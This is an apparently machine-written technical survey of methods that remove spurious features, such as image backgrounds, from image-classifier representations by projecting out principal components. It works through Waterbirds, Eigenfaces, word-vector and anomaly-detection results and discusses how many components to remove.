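# Removing spurious correlations from image-model features by projecting out principal components, and choosing how many to remove

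## Spurious features, principal components and projection

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "waterbird" or "landbird". It is trained on images that people have labelled, and it can learn to use anything in them that correlates with the label. If nearly all the waterbirds in the training images sit on lakes, water predicts "waterbird" about as well as the bird does. The background is then a spurious attribute, meaning a property that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A classifier that relies on the background will do well on similar images but will probably mislabel a duck in a forest.

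The problem also occurs with images of things other than birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, collect examples from earlier research. Most photographs of tench (a freshwater fish) in the ImageNet dataset show a fisherman holding the fish. Networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the chest X-rays.

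Some remedies modify the features a trained network computes, without changing the network itself. An image's features, also called its representation, are the long vector of numbers the network computes just before its last layer. If the background is encoded in only a few directions in the space of these vectors, it should be possible to remove those directions and keep the rest.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

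Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues set up in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Researchers still test methods on both, as in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026).

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in an older collection and pasting them onto new scenes, with ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each kind appears equally often on land and on water, because a 95% skew would have left too few images in the rare groups to measure performance on them. Sagawa and colleagues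 warn that this balance is a convenience, since people who set aside part of their own data for validation would get a skewed set.

CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities. The classifier has to tell whether a person's hair is blond, and the spurious attribute is their sex. Its three splits all have much the same skew.

A group is the set of images that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so each dataset has four. *ExMap* (2024) and *Mind the GAP* (2024) give the same counts for all of them.

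| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| | All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
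| | Man, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| | All | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

On Waterbirds, classifying by background alone would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. On CelebA, by contrast, classifying by sex alone can't beat always answering "not blond", which is right 85% of the time, because most of the women are not blond either. But only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so evidence that a face is a man's is also strong evidence against "blond".

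### Why average accuracy hides the failure

Standard training minimises the classifier's average loss over the training images, with no correction for groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, in this way. On Waterbirds, its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%. On CelebA, its average accuracy was 94.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

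This barely lowers average accuracy because the failing groups are tiny. Unlike the training set, the Waterbirds test set is balanced, so Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up only 56 of the 4,795 training images, so a classifier could get every test image in that group wrong and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. The problem doesn't show up in training accuracy either, because the same network scored 100% on the training images in every Waterbirds group.

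Worst-group accuracy for standard training also varies between papers. With the same type of network on the same dataset, Kirichenko and colleagues measured 74.9% and *ExMap* reports 76.8%. A method's gain therefore means little unless the baseline comes from the same experiment.

Newer networks still have this problem. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, on Waterbirds without training it on that dataset. It scored 74.5% on average and 51.3% on the worst group.

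### Frozen features and linear probes

Kirichenko and colleagues checked whether networks that misclassify waterbirds in forests had still learned to recognize the birds. They tested networks on the usual images and on the same kind of birds against plain grey. A network trained with the 95% skew scored 73.8% on its worst group with the backgrounds and 93.7% without them. Another, trained on data in which every bird matched its background, scored 38.4% with the backgrounds and 94% without them. A network trained on grey-background images scored 95.5%, only slightly higher. The skewed networks had therefore learned the task feature, the part of the representation that tells one kind of bird from the other, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background.

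That result is the main reason for leaving the network unchanged and working on its frozen features. *SAGE* (2026) describes extracting these features by replacing the network's last layer with an identity map, which passes its input through unchanged, and recording the output. For a ResNet-50, the output is 2,048 numbers per image, according to *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023). A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen features. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and picks the label from the sign of the total.

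### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Take the feature vectors of $n$ images, subtract their mean from each, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $X$. The covariance matrix $C$, which records how each pair of features varies together, is then

$$C = \frac{X^\top X}{n-1}, \qquad C = U \Lambda U^\top$$

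The columns of $U$ are the principal components, unit vectors at right angles to one another. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variances along them, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), in a different setting, computes the components one at a time instead. It finds the unit direction $a$ of greatest variance, subtracts from every vector $z$ its part along that direction, $(a^\top z)a$, and repeats on what remains.

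This calculation uses no labels for the kind of bird or background. The first component is the direction in which the images differ most. It may correspond to the difference between forest and sea backgrounds, but it could equally correspond to the size of the bird or the brightness of the photograph.

There is some reason to suspect the leading components all the same. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study the max-margin classifier, the smallest set of weights that puts every training image on the correct side with a margin of at least 1. Logistic regression approaches it when a linear classifier can separate the data and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) is very weak. If $v_k$ is the classifier's weight on component $k$ after rescaling that component to unit variance, the quantity that training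 minimises is

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A classifier can therefore rely on a high-variance component with only small weights. If the background moves the features more than the bird does, the classifier with the smallest weights uses the background for most images and fits the few exceptions using incidental details that distinguish them. Holstege and colleagues find this in simulated data. It would also explain why a network classified all 56 training images of waterbirds in forests correctly but did poorly on new ones, though that experiment did not test the explanation.

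Their simulation shows what the first component looks like, too. Each simulated example has one number near +1 or −1 for the true class and another near +5 or −5 for the spurious attribute, with the two signs agreeing 90% of the time. (It also has many small noise coordinates, which can be ignored here.) With their settings, the covariance matrix of the two numbers works out as

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 4 \\ 4 & 25.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

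and its first component is roughly (0.16, 0.99). That is almost pure background, with a slight tilt towards the class because class and background usually agree. Deleting it would take a little of the class signal along with the background. And if the class had the larger scale, the same calculation would put the class first.

### Projecting a direction out

Suppose the unwanted directions are known. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, write the removal as

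$$z' = (I - VV^\top)z$$

Here $z$ is a feature vector, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the columns of $V$ are the $k$ directions to remove, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The formula subtracts $VV^\top z$, the part of $z$ that lies along those directions.

Take an invented case with three features, $z = (5, 5, 2)$, and a single unwanted direction, $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$.

1. Measure how far $z$ extends along $v$: $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 + 0 \times 2 = 7$.
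2. Multiply the direction by that amount: $7v = (4.2, 5.6, 0)$.
3. Subtract: $z' = (5, 5, 2) - (4.2, 5.6, 0) = (0.8, -0.6, 2)$.

The result has no component along $v$, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. A second image with features $(8, 9, 2)$, which differs from the first only by five more units of $v$, has the same $z'$, so no classifier that uses only $z'$ can distinguish the two. The projected vectors still have three entries but vary in only two dimensions.

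For projection to remove a background cleanly, the features of a bird in a forest should be roughly the sum of a bird part and a forest part. Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto random scenes 300,000 times and compared the features of each composite with the sum of the features of the object and the scene. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.82 for one version of CLIP and 0.72 for a network of the same design trained on ImageNet labels. These scores are encouraging but probably somewhat inflated, because CLIP-type features of natural images all point in broadly similar directions. The two parts also may not be at right angles. If the bird part points partly in the same direction as the forest part, removing the forest part also removes some of the bird part.

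### Keeping components and deleting them

People usually use principal component analysis in the opposite way, keeping the first few components and discarding the rest to compress or plot data. *SAGE*, for example, keeps two components to plot features. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes defences that drop low-variance components to weaken adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an image meant to fool a classifier. In the three-number example, keeping only $v$ gives $(4.2, 5.6, 0)$ and deleting it gives $(0.8, -0.6, 2)$. Papers may describe either operation as "applying PCA", so it helps to check which one they use.

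Darbinyan and colleagues fitted a linear probe to ResNet-50 features of Waterbirds and got 60.2% worst-group accuracy from all 2,048 dimensions, but 51.3% when they kept only the 20 leading principal components. They explain that the leading components of the raw features "usually contain spurious features". The drop is consistent with that explanation, but it does not show that removing those 20 components would help, because keeping only them also discards 2,028 others, some of which presumably carried information about the bird.

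### The old classifier and a refitted one

There are two ways to classify the projected features. The first is to feed them to the network's existing last layer. In the example, suppose that layer's weights are $w = (1, 1, -2)$, a positive total means "waterbird", and the image shows a landbird over the sea. The original features give $5 + 5 - 4 = 6$, so the classifier confidently mislabels the bird as a waterbird. The projected features give $0.8 - 0.6 - 4 = -3.8$, which changes the answer to "landbird". The total $w^\top(I - VV^\top)z$ is the same whether the projection is applied to $z$ or to $w$, so this method is equivalent to editing the old classifier's weights. The rest of the classifier is unchanged, including any reliance on background that lies outside $V$.

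The second way is to fit a new linear classifier to the projected features, as Holstege and colleagues do in their 2024 paper. A new classifier can give more weight to the bird features that remain. It can also use the background again if the projection missed some of it, since the background would still indicate the right label for 95% of the skewed training images. If an experiment refits on images with balanced groups instead, the refitting alone may have produced the gain. Testing this requires a comparison with refitting on the unprojected features.

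Principal component analysis works on centred features, so applying the projection formula to uncentred features also removes the mean's component along $V$. Refitting the classifier corrects for this through its constant term. Without refitting, each of the classifier's scores shifts by the same amount for every image.

### Which directions, and how many

All of this takes $V$ as given, but approaches differ in how they find it. One deletes the leading components based only on their variance, while another checks what each component responds to and deletes only those that track the background. With labels for the spurious attribute, one can aim for linear erasure, after which no linear classifier predicts the attribute better than a constant guess. But Holstege and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that such labels can mislead. If cows usually stand on grass, a classifier trained to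 detect grass may use the cow's horns, and deleting the directions it uses also deletes information about the horns. Some methods therefore try to protect the directions the task needs, while other researchers would delete nothing and change only the classifier.

The other open question is the cut-off $k$, the number of directions to remove. With a ResNet-50, $k$ can be anything from 0 to 2,048. Removing too few directions leaves background information that the classifier can use, while removing too many also discards information about the bird. Choosing $k$ by comparing worst-group accuracy on validation images requires group labels, and on Waterbirds that accuracy may be calculated from only 133 images.

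## Removing the leading components without labels

The simplest way to choose which directions to remove is to take the first $k$ principal components without checking what they respond to. Nobody has to label the backgrounds, or even know that backgrounds are the problem. The method assumes that nuisance variation, which is unrelated to the task, changes the features more than task-relevant variation does.

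There is some evidence for that assumption. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that when networks learned an easy feature and a hard one at the same time, the easy feature took up more of the variance in the representation. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy one still dominated. Water is presumably easier to detect than the shape of a bill, so it may dominate in the same way. Holstege and colleagues start from a similar premise, but they claim only that spurious features tend to have high variance, and they recommend whitening, which rescales all components to equal variance instead of deleting any.

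### Faces in changing light

An early version of the method comes from face recognition. The Eigenface technique ran principal component analysis on the pixels of face photographs, kept the leading components, and identified a new face by finding the nearest training image in the reduced space. Changes in lighting often alter the pixels more than a change of person does, so lighting accounted for much of the variation in the leading components. Some researchers suggested dropping the first three components.

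A few directions might be enough to capture the lighting, because the brightness of each pixel on a matte surface without shadows depends linearly on three numbers that describe the light's direction and strength. If a face were such a surface, all images of it from one viewpoint would lie in a three-dimensional space. But real faces cast shadows and have shiny patches, and each face has its own three-dimensional space, so three components shared by all faces are not guaranteed to capture the lighting.

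*Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces* (Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman, 1997) tested the suggestion on two databases. The Harvard database had 66 images of each of five people, with the light at angles of up to 75° from the camera. The Yale database had 16 people in ten conditions each, including changes in lighting, expression and whether they wore glasses. The Harvard tests used ten components and the Yale tests 30. The table gives the percentage of faces each method misidentified.

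| Training images | Test images | Leading components | Same number, after dropping the first three | All components | Fisherface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, light within 15° | 30° | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 45° | 41.5 | 27.7 | 33.9 | 4.6 |
| Harvard, within 15° and at 75° | 30° | 11.1 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 45° | 33.9 | 20.0 | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| | 60° | 20.0 | 12.9 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| Yale, all other images | Close crop | 24.4 | 15.3 | 23.9 | 7.3 |
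| | Full face | 19.4 | 10.8 | 20.0 | 0.6 |

Dropping the first three components lowered the error in six of the seven tests and made no difference in the other. The benefit on the Harvard tests is somewhat smaller than it appears, because the version without components 1–3 used components 4–13 and so also gained components 11–13. In three of the five Harvard tests, keeping every component worked better than dropping any. The Yale result is clearer because going from 30 components to all of them barely changed the error, so the fall from 24.4% to 15.3% must come mostly from dropping the first three.

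The Fisherface method, proposed by Belhumeur and colleagues, had the lowest or joint-lowest error in every row of the table. It looks for directions in which different people differ a lot compared with different photographs of the same person. This requires identity labels, which a face recogniser needs anyway, but no lighting labels. Belhumeur and colleagues doubted that the first few components would contain only lighting, and warned that removing them could discard information about identity. They also noted that all the methods did worse when the background behind the faces varied.

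Another of their experiments shows a limitation of any method that ignores the task. They tried to detect whether people were wearing glasses, using 36 images, half of them with glasses. Ten principal components gave an error rate of 52.6%, about the same as guessing, compared with 5.3% for Fisherfaces. The principal components of a set of photographs are the same whatever the task, but the useful ones differ. For example, a method for estimating the direction of the light would need the components that a face recogniser removes.

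### Word vectors and the one-in-a-hundred rule

The best-known rule for how many components to delete comes from language processing. A word vector is a list of numbers, typically 300 of them, that represents a word in such a way that similar words get similar vectors. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that the vectors in every collection they examined shared a large common part, and that a few directions held much of the remaining variation. Their procedure has three steps:

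1. Subtract the mean vector from every word vector.
2. Compute the principal components of the result.
3. Project out the first $D$ components, where $D$ is about $d/100$ and $d$ is the length of the vectors.

For a vector of 300 numbers, that means about three components. They removed three from word2vec and two from GloVe, both widely used sets of word vectors. The first two components tracked how common a word is, which carries little information about its meaning.

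The gains were modest but fairly consistent. On seven datasets that compare the similarity of word vectors with human judgements, the average improvement was 1.7 points, though one score, for GloVe on the RG65 dataset, fell from 77.0 to 74.4. On 21 datasets of sentence similarity, the average gain was 4%. Mu and Viswanath also trained neural networks to classify text using the vectors, and 34 of 40 combinations of dataset, vectors and network improved.

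Most of these tasks compare vectors by the angle between them. A large component unrelated to meaning distorts every comparison, and there is no training step to reduce its influence. The nearest-neighbour face recognisers had the same weakness. A linear probe can learn to give such a component a small weight, so word-similarity results may overstate how much deletion would help a probe.

Mu and Viswanath say that the best number of components to remove, $D$, depends on the vectors and the application. Their rule would remove about 20 components from the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, but they tested it only on word vectors.

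### Estimating the nuisance from a few images

Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, apply a similar projection to factory inspection. An anomaly detector compares the features of a new photograph with those of defect-free products, and a change in lighting or camera position can make a good product look defective. They take $k$ photographs from the new production lot, where $k$ is at most eight, and someone first checks that the products in them are normal. The network divides each photograph into a grid of cells and computes a feature vector for each cell. For every position in the grid, the method then works as follows:

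1. Average the $k$ vectors at that position to get a mean, $\mu$.
2. Subtract $\mu$ from each of them, and find the directions in which the results vary. Since the $k$ differences add up to zero, there are at most $k-1$ such directions.
3. For each new vector $f$, remove the part of its deviation from $\mu$ that lies along those directions, which form the columns of $V$:

$$f' = f - VV^\top(f - \mu)$$

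With eight photographs, this removes up to seven directions per cell. The number of photographs fixes the cut-off, so there is nothing to tune.

The main measure was image AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random defective image a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. On two benchmarks with deliberate changes such as new lighting or viewpoints, AUROC rose by an average of 13.8 points across the seven detectors whose image scores the correction could affect. On one of these benchmarks, the AUROC of one detector built on DINOv2, a network trained without labels, rose from 70.9 to 85.8. On two benchmarks without deliberate changes, the effects were small and mixed.

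The uncorrected detectors had not seen the eight calibration photographs, so Han and colleagues also tested other corrections that used them. Using a single subspace for the whole image left performance near the baseline, so most of the benefit seems to come from treating each position separately. This only makes sense if the products line up from one photograph to the next. Birds don't line up this way, and a classifier that uses one vector per image has no separate positions to correct. The gains were also smaller when Han and colleagues tested on physical scenes absent from the calibration photographs.

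The method can't distinguish lighting from ordinary differences between good products, so it removes both. The calibration photographs all show normal products, so the difference between normal and defective products doesn't influence which directions are chosen. This only partly protects the information needed to detect defects, because defects can still affect the features along those directions, and Han and colleagues warn that the correction can then do harm. Detection still improved when three of the eight calibration photographs showed defects. When the principal components come from a whole training set, differences between classes can influence the directions too, because the set includes images of every class.

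### What happens when the nuisance predicts the label

In the face databases, each person sat for the same number of photographs under a similar range of conditions, so lighting did not predict identity. With a spurious correlation, the nuisance predicts the label, which changes what the first component contains.

Take an invented case in which each image has two features. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and let $a$ be $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. Each value is equally common, and the two agree in 95% of images, as in the Waterbirds training set, which gives a correlation of 0.9. The features are

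$$x_1 = y + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = 2a + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is normal with variance 1 and independent for each feature. The bird signal has size 1 and the background signal has size 2. The variances are therefore $1 + 1 = 2$ and $4 + 1 = 5$, and the covariance is $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.8 \\ 1.8 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first component of this matrix is about $(0.42, 0.91)$, with a variance of 5.84. It is mostly background, as the method assumes, but it tilts about 25° towards the bird feature. Only the second component, $(0.91, -0.42)$, survives when we delete the first. An image's value along it is

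$$0.91x_1 - 0.42x_2 \approx 0.91y - 0.85a + \text{noise}$$

The background still contributes, but with its sign reversed, so the classifier now uses a land background as evidence for a waterbird. The two terms add up to 1.75 for a waterbird on land, but nearly cancel for a waterbird on water, leaving 0.06, which is much smaller than the noise.

The next table compares three linear classifiers on this example, assuming unlimited training data with the 95% skew. The first is a least-squares fit to both features.

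| Classifier uses | Bird matches background | Bird conflicts with background | Average at 95% skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 98% | 23% | 95% |
| What remains after deleting the first component | 52% | 96% | 54% |
| The bird feature alone | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The deletion raises worst-group accuracy from 23% to 52%, but it reduces the classifier to little better than chance on 95% of the images. A reader who saw only the worst-group accuracy would therefore judge the deletion a success. Deleting the background feature exactly would have given 84% accuracy in every group.

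The problem persists even when the background signal is much stronger. The first component then points more nearly along the background feature, with a tilt of only about 10° for a background signal of size 5. But this smaller tilt multiplies a larger signal, so the remainder is about $0.98y - 0.89a$, with accuracies of 54% and 97%. As the background signal grows without limit, the remainder approaches $y - 0.9a$.

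This happens because principal components are uncorrelated by construction. If the first component is essentially the background, the remaining components must be uncorrelated with the background. Bird type does correlate with the background, so the remaining components can only contain the bird signal with some of the background subtracted from it.

The harm from this depends on the amount of noise. In the simulation by Holstege and colleagues described earlier, where the noise is a tenth the size of each signal, deleting the first component of the two informative numbers would still leave about 94% accuracy on matching images and nearly 100% on conflicting ones. The bias is reversed there too, but the small remaining gap between the classes is large enough to detect despite the noise.

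The example also shows why calibrating on a single class helps. Among landbirds alone, $y$ is constant, so the covariance matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.76 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its first component is exactly the background feature. This requires class labels but no background labels. The drawback is that the background varies much less within a class. Only 184 of the 3,682 landbirds in the Waterbirds training set are on water, and among 2,048 real features, plenty of other things could vary more than that.

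### A test on Waterbirds features

In 2023, Darbinyan and colleagues used Waterbirds to look for background information in the features of three networks that had not been fine-tuned on it: a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a larger convolutional network called RegNetY, and DINOv2. For each network, they trained linear probes on the skewed training set without regularisation.

Darbinyan and colleagues began with single neurons, the individual numbers in the feature vector. A segmentation program marked which pixels of each training image belonged to the bird. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, then estimated how much each pixel influenced each neuron. A neuron's score was its average attribution per bird pixel minus its average per background pixel, averaged over the training set. They kept only the neurons with the highest scores.

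For the ResNet-50, this improved worst-group accuracy for selections of up to about 260 neurons. Selecting 100 neurons raised it from 60.2% to 67.7%. RegNetY also improved, for selections of up to at least 1,000 neurons. Dropping neurons only made DINOv2's results worse. Its neurons had more similar scores, so probably few responded mainly to the bird or mainly to the background.

Darbinyan and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the features before scoring them. A rotation keeps all the information but mixes the neurons. With the 300 best rotated coordinates, the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy was 55.8%, lower than the 60.2% it reached with all the features. Selecting neurons had worked because the original neurons, unlike random directions, partly separated bird from background.

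This raised the question of whether some other linear transformation would separate them better. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder, which converts the features $z$ into a new set of numbers and then reconstructs $z$ from them. The new numbers form three blocks. One block, $z_y$, has to predict the type of bird, another, $z_c$, has to predict the background, and $z_n$ holds whatever else the reconstruction needs. The loss was

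$$L = \text{ce}(\hat{y}, y) + \text{ce}(\hat{c}, c) + 10\lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert + 50\,\text{HSIC}(z_y, z_c)$$

The first two terms penalise wrong predictions of the bird and the background, and the third penalises poor reconstruction. HSIC measures statistical dependence, so the last term pushes the bird and background blocks towards independence. Bird and background are correlated in the skewed data, so enforcing independence there would make no sense. Darbinyan and colleagues therefore repeated images from the rare groups until all four groups were the same size, which requires a background label for every training image.

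The results for the ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Features given to the probe | Extra information needed | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | None | 83.1 ± 1.2 | 60.2 ± 1.8 |
| Top 20 principal components | None | 81.7 ± 0.8 | 51.3 ± 2.0 |
| Best 100 neurons | Bird masks | 88.0 ± 0.3 | 67.7 ± 1.3 |
| Best 300 coordinates after random rotation | Bird masks | 81.4 ± 1.1 | 55.8 ± 2.7 |
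| Bird block of the autoencoder | Group labels | 91.2 ± 0.3 | 78.7 ± 0.3 |
| Top 20 principal components of the bird block | Group labels | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 81.7 ± 1.1 |
| Best 20 neurons of the bird block | Group labels and bird masks | 93.5 ± 0.1 | 81.0 ± 0.6 |
| All 2,048, probe trained on test images with balanced backgrounds | Balanced data | 92.3 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 3.9 |

The last row estimates the best that a probe of this kind could do. The result for the top 20 components of the bird block is within that estimate's margin of error. Choosing the best 20 neurons from the whole encoding, instead of from the bird block, gave the same 81.0%. Oddly, a probe on the whole encoding also beat a probe on the raw features by six points, although the encoding should contain no information that the features lack. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder lost some information, some of which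 happened to be about the background.

Keeping 20 components therefore hurt in one place and helped in another, probably because the signals were scaled differently. To build the bird block, the encoder has to shrink the directions that carry background, so most of the variance left in the block should come from the bird. The leading components then contain the information needed for classification, so deleting them would be a mistake. Whether to delete the leading components depends on how strongly the representation scales each signal.

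### What the test implies about deletion

Darbinyan and colleagues kept only the top 20 components and did not train a probe on the other 2,028, so they did not test what happens when the top 20 are removed. By coincidence, Mu and Viswanath's rule would also remove 20 components from a ResNet-50's features.

The 51.3% does show that the top 20 raw components contain enough background information to mislead a probe. When the probe had only those components, average accuracy hardly changed but worst-group accuracy fell by nine points. So the leading components seem to contain more information about the background, relative to the bird, than the full set does.

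They also contain a good deal of information about the bird. A classifier that used only the background would treat waterbirds on land and landbirds on land alike, so it could reach 50% accuracy on its worst group only by guessing at random on every image, and its average would then also be 50%. The probe on 20 components averaged 81.7%. Deleting those components would therefore remove information about the bird, and the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining features could make up for it. If the components were computed from the skewed training set, the tilt from the two-feature example could make this worse.

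### Four components in a fine-tuned network

The results differ when the network has been trained on the dataset itself. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, fine-tuned one ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and another on CelebA. The first four principal components of the last-layer features accounted for about 99% of the variance. They then trained linear classifiers on all the features and on those four components alone, using either the full skewed data or a subsample with groups of equal size.

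| Dataset | Training data | Worst-group accuracy, all features | Worst-group accuracy, four components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Skewed | 63% | 66% |
| | Balanced | 88% | 89% |
| CelebA | Skewed | 36% | 40% |
| | Balanced | 83% | 83% |

With balanced training data, the first four components were enough to reach 89% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, as high as with all 2,048 features. These four components hold most of the variance, so they also contain the information that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Fine-tuning probably spreads the images out along the directions the last layer uses to classify them, and those directions carry information about both the bird and the background.

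For such a network, deleting the leading components looks like a bad idea. Removing four would leave about 1% of the variance, and removing 20 would leave less. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not test this, and a classifier can still use low-variance directions by giving them large weights. But there is little reason to delete those four components, since the balanced results show that a classifier with the right weights does well using them alone.

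The skewed results also differ from those of Darbinyan and colleagues. Keeping only the leading components lowered worst-group accuracy by nine points with the ImageNet features but made little difference with the fine-tuned ones. The same architecture on the same dataset can therefore need different treatment depending on how it was trained.

### Newer networks

ResNet-50 is an old design, and these two studies date from 2022 and 2023. More recent work has examined the leading components of newer networks, but mostly for other purposes.

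Some published evidence supports the assumption behind deletion. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), a paper on planning with learned models of the world, finds that the first component of features from DINOv2 and two similar networks, SimDINOv2 and iBOT, is associated with backgrounds and distracting objects in a simulated maze, but cautions that this may not hold for every network or environment. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) studies networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of images, and finds leading components that respond strongly to a patch's position in the image. These are components of patch features, so the finding may not apply to the single vector that a bird classifier would use. *DINO-Tok* (2025) reports that a small number of components hold most of the variance in DINO features. This suggests that the concentration is not limited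 to fine-tuned ResNets, but it does not show whether the variance comes from objects or backgrounds.

The most direct recent test of deletion is in *What Egocentric Video Embeddings Encode and How to Combine Them* (2026), which is about recognising people's activities from body-worn cameras and motion sensors. Removing the top components of each participant's video features before using them to build a graph changed macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives every activity equal weight) as follows:

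| Components removed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.843 |
| 30 | 0.852 |
| 80 | 0.843 |
| 120 | 0.833 |

Removing the first 30 components worked best of the settings tried for all four video networks. Removing only the first two produced gains of just 0.002 to 0.004. Yet the first 30 were also the most informative components. They held 77.2% of the variance within a participant, and the activity explained an average of 26.6% of the variation along each, compared with 4.7% for components 31–100.

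So deletion can help even when the deleted components are mostly useful, and the graph may be the reason. If it links clips with similar features, a few high-variance components will largely determine which clips count as similar, and removing them gives the others more influence. That would be the same benefit as in the word-similarity tests, and a linear probe could get much of it by changing its weights. A better score after deletion is therefore weak evidence that the deleted components were spurious. Establishing that requires examining what each component responds to.

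## Inspecting components and removing only the spurious ones

Another method is to work out what each component responds to and delete only those that respond to something irrelevant. Unlike deleting components by rank, this can remove a spurious component of any rank and keep a useful one even if it ranks first.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It looked for harmful spurious features, meaning those that are enough to make a classifier predict the class even when the object is absent. In its main example, many of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs include a bird feeder, and networks trained on them label a picture of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird". Test accuracy is unlikely to reveal this, because feeders appear in the training images only under that label, and the same is presumably true of the test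 images. Other harmful features do cause test errors. Water jets appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so networks label many fountains as fireboats.

### Splitting a class score into components

The method is called class-wise neural PCA. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of image $x$, and let $w_k$ be the weights that the network's last layer gives them for class $k$. It has three steps:

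1. Multiply each feature by its weight for the class, $\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$. These products add up to the class's score, apart from a constant $b_k$.
2. Take the training images of class $k$ only, subtract their mean $\bar\psi_k$, and compute the principal components $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of the result.
3. Write the class score as a sum of contributions from the components:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}, \qquad \alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf{1}^\top v_l)\; v_l^\top\big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)$$

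Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, so $\mathbf{1}^\top v_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. The number $\alpha_l(x)$ is how much component $l$ raises or lowers this image's score compared with the average training image of the class.

The weighting in step 1 shrinks any feature to which the last layer gives little or no weight for this class. Working within a single class, as in step 2, avoids the tilt towards the bird that occurred in the two-feature example.

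### Choosing components for people to look at

Each class has 2,048 components, too many for a person to inspect. The variance falls quickly from one component to the next, so Neuhaus and colleagues kept only the 128 with the highest variance. For each one, they started with a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels over 200 steps to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. For one hummingbird component, the resulting image shows a feeder and no bird.

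This only works with an adversarially robust network, one trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. With an ordinary network, the same procedure produces noise. The network used is therefore a robust ResNet-50, although it classifies only 57.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly.

From the 128 components, they kept the ten whose generated pictures the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. A person then looked at each component's picture, the five training images with the largest $\alpha_l$, and heatmaps of the regions that $\alpha_l$ depended on. The person marked the component as spurious if it met all of these conditions:

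- the generated picture mainly showed an object that does not belong to the class
- the five training images consistently showed that object
- the heatmaps were mostly off the class object.

Inspecting one class took about 45 seconds, and all 1,000 took about 13 hours. The first labeller marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked those and dropped any they disagreed with, which left 322 components in 233 classes.

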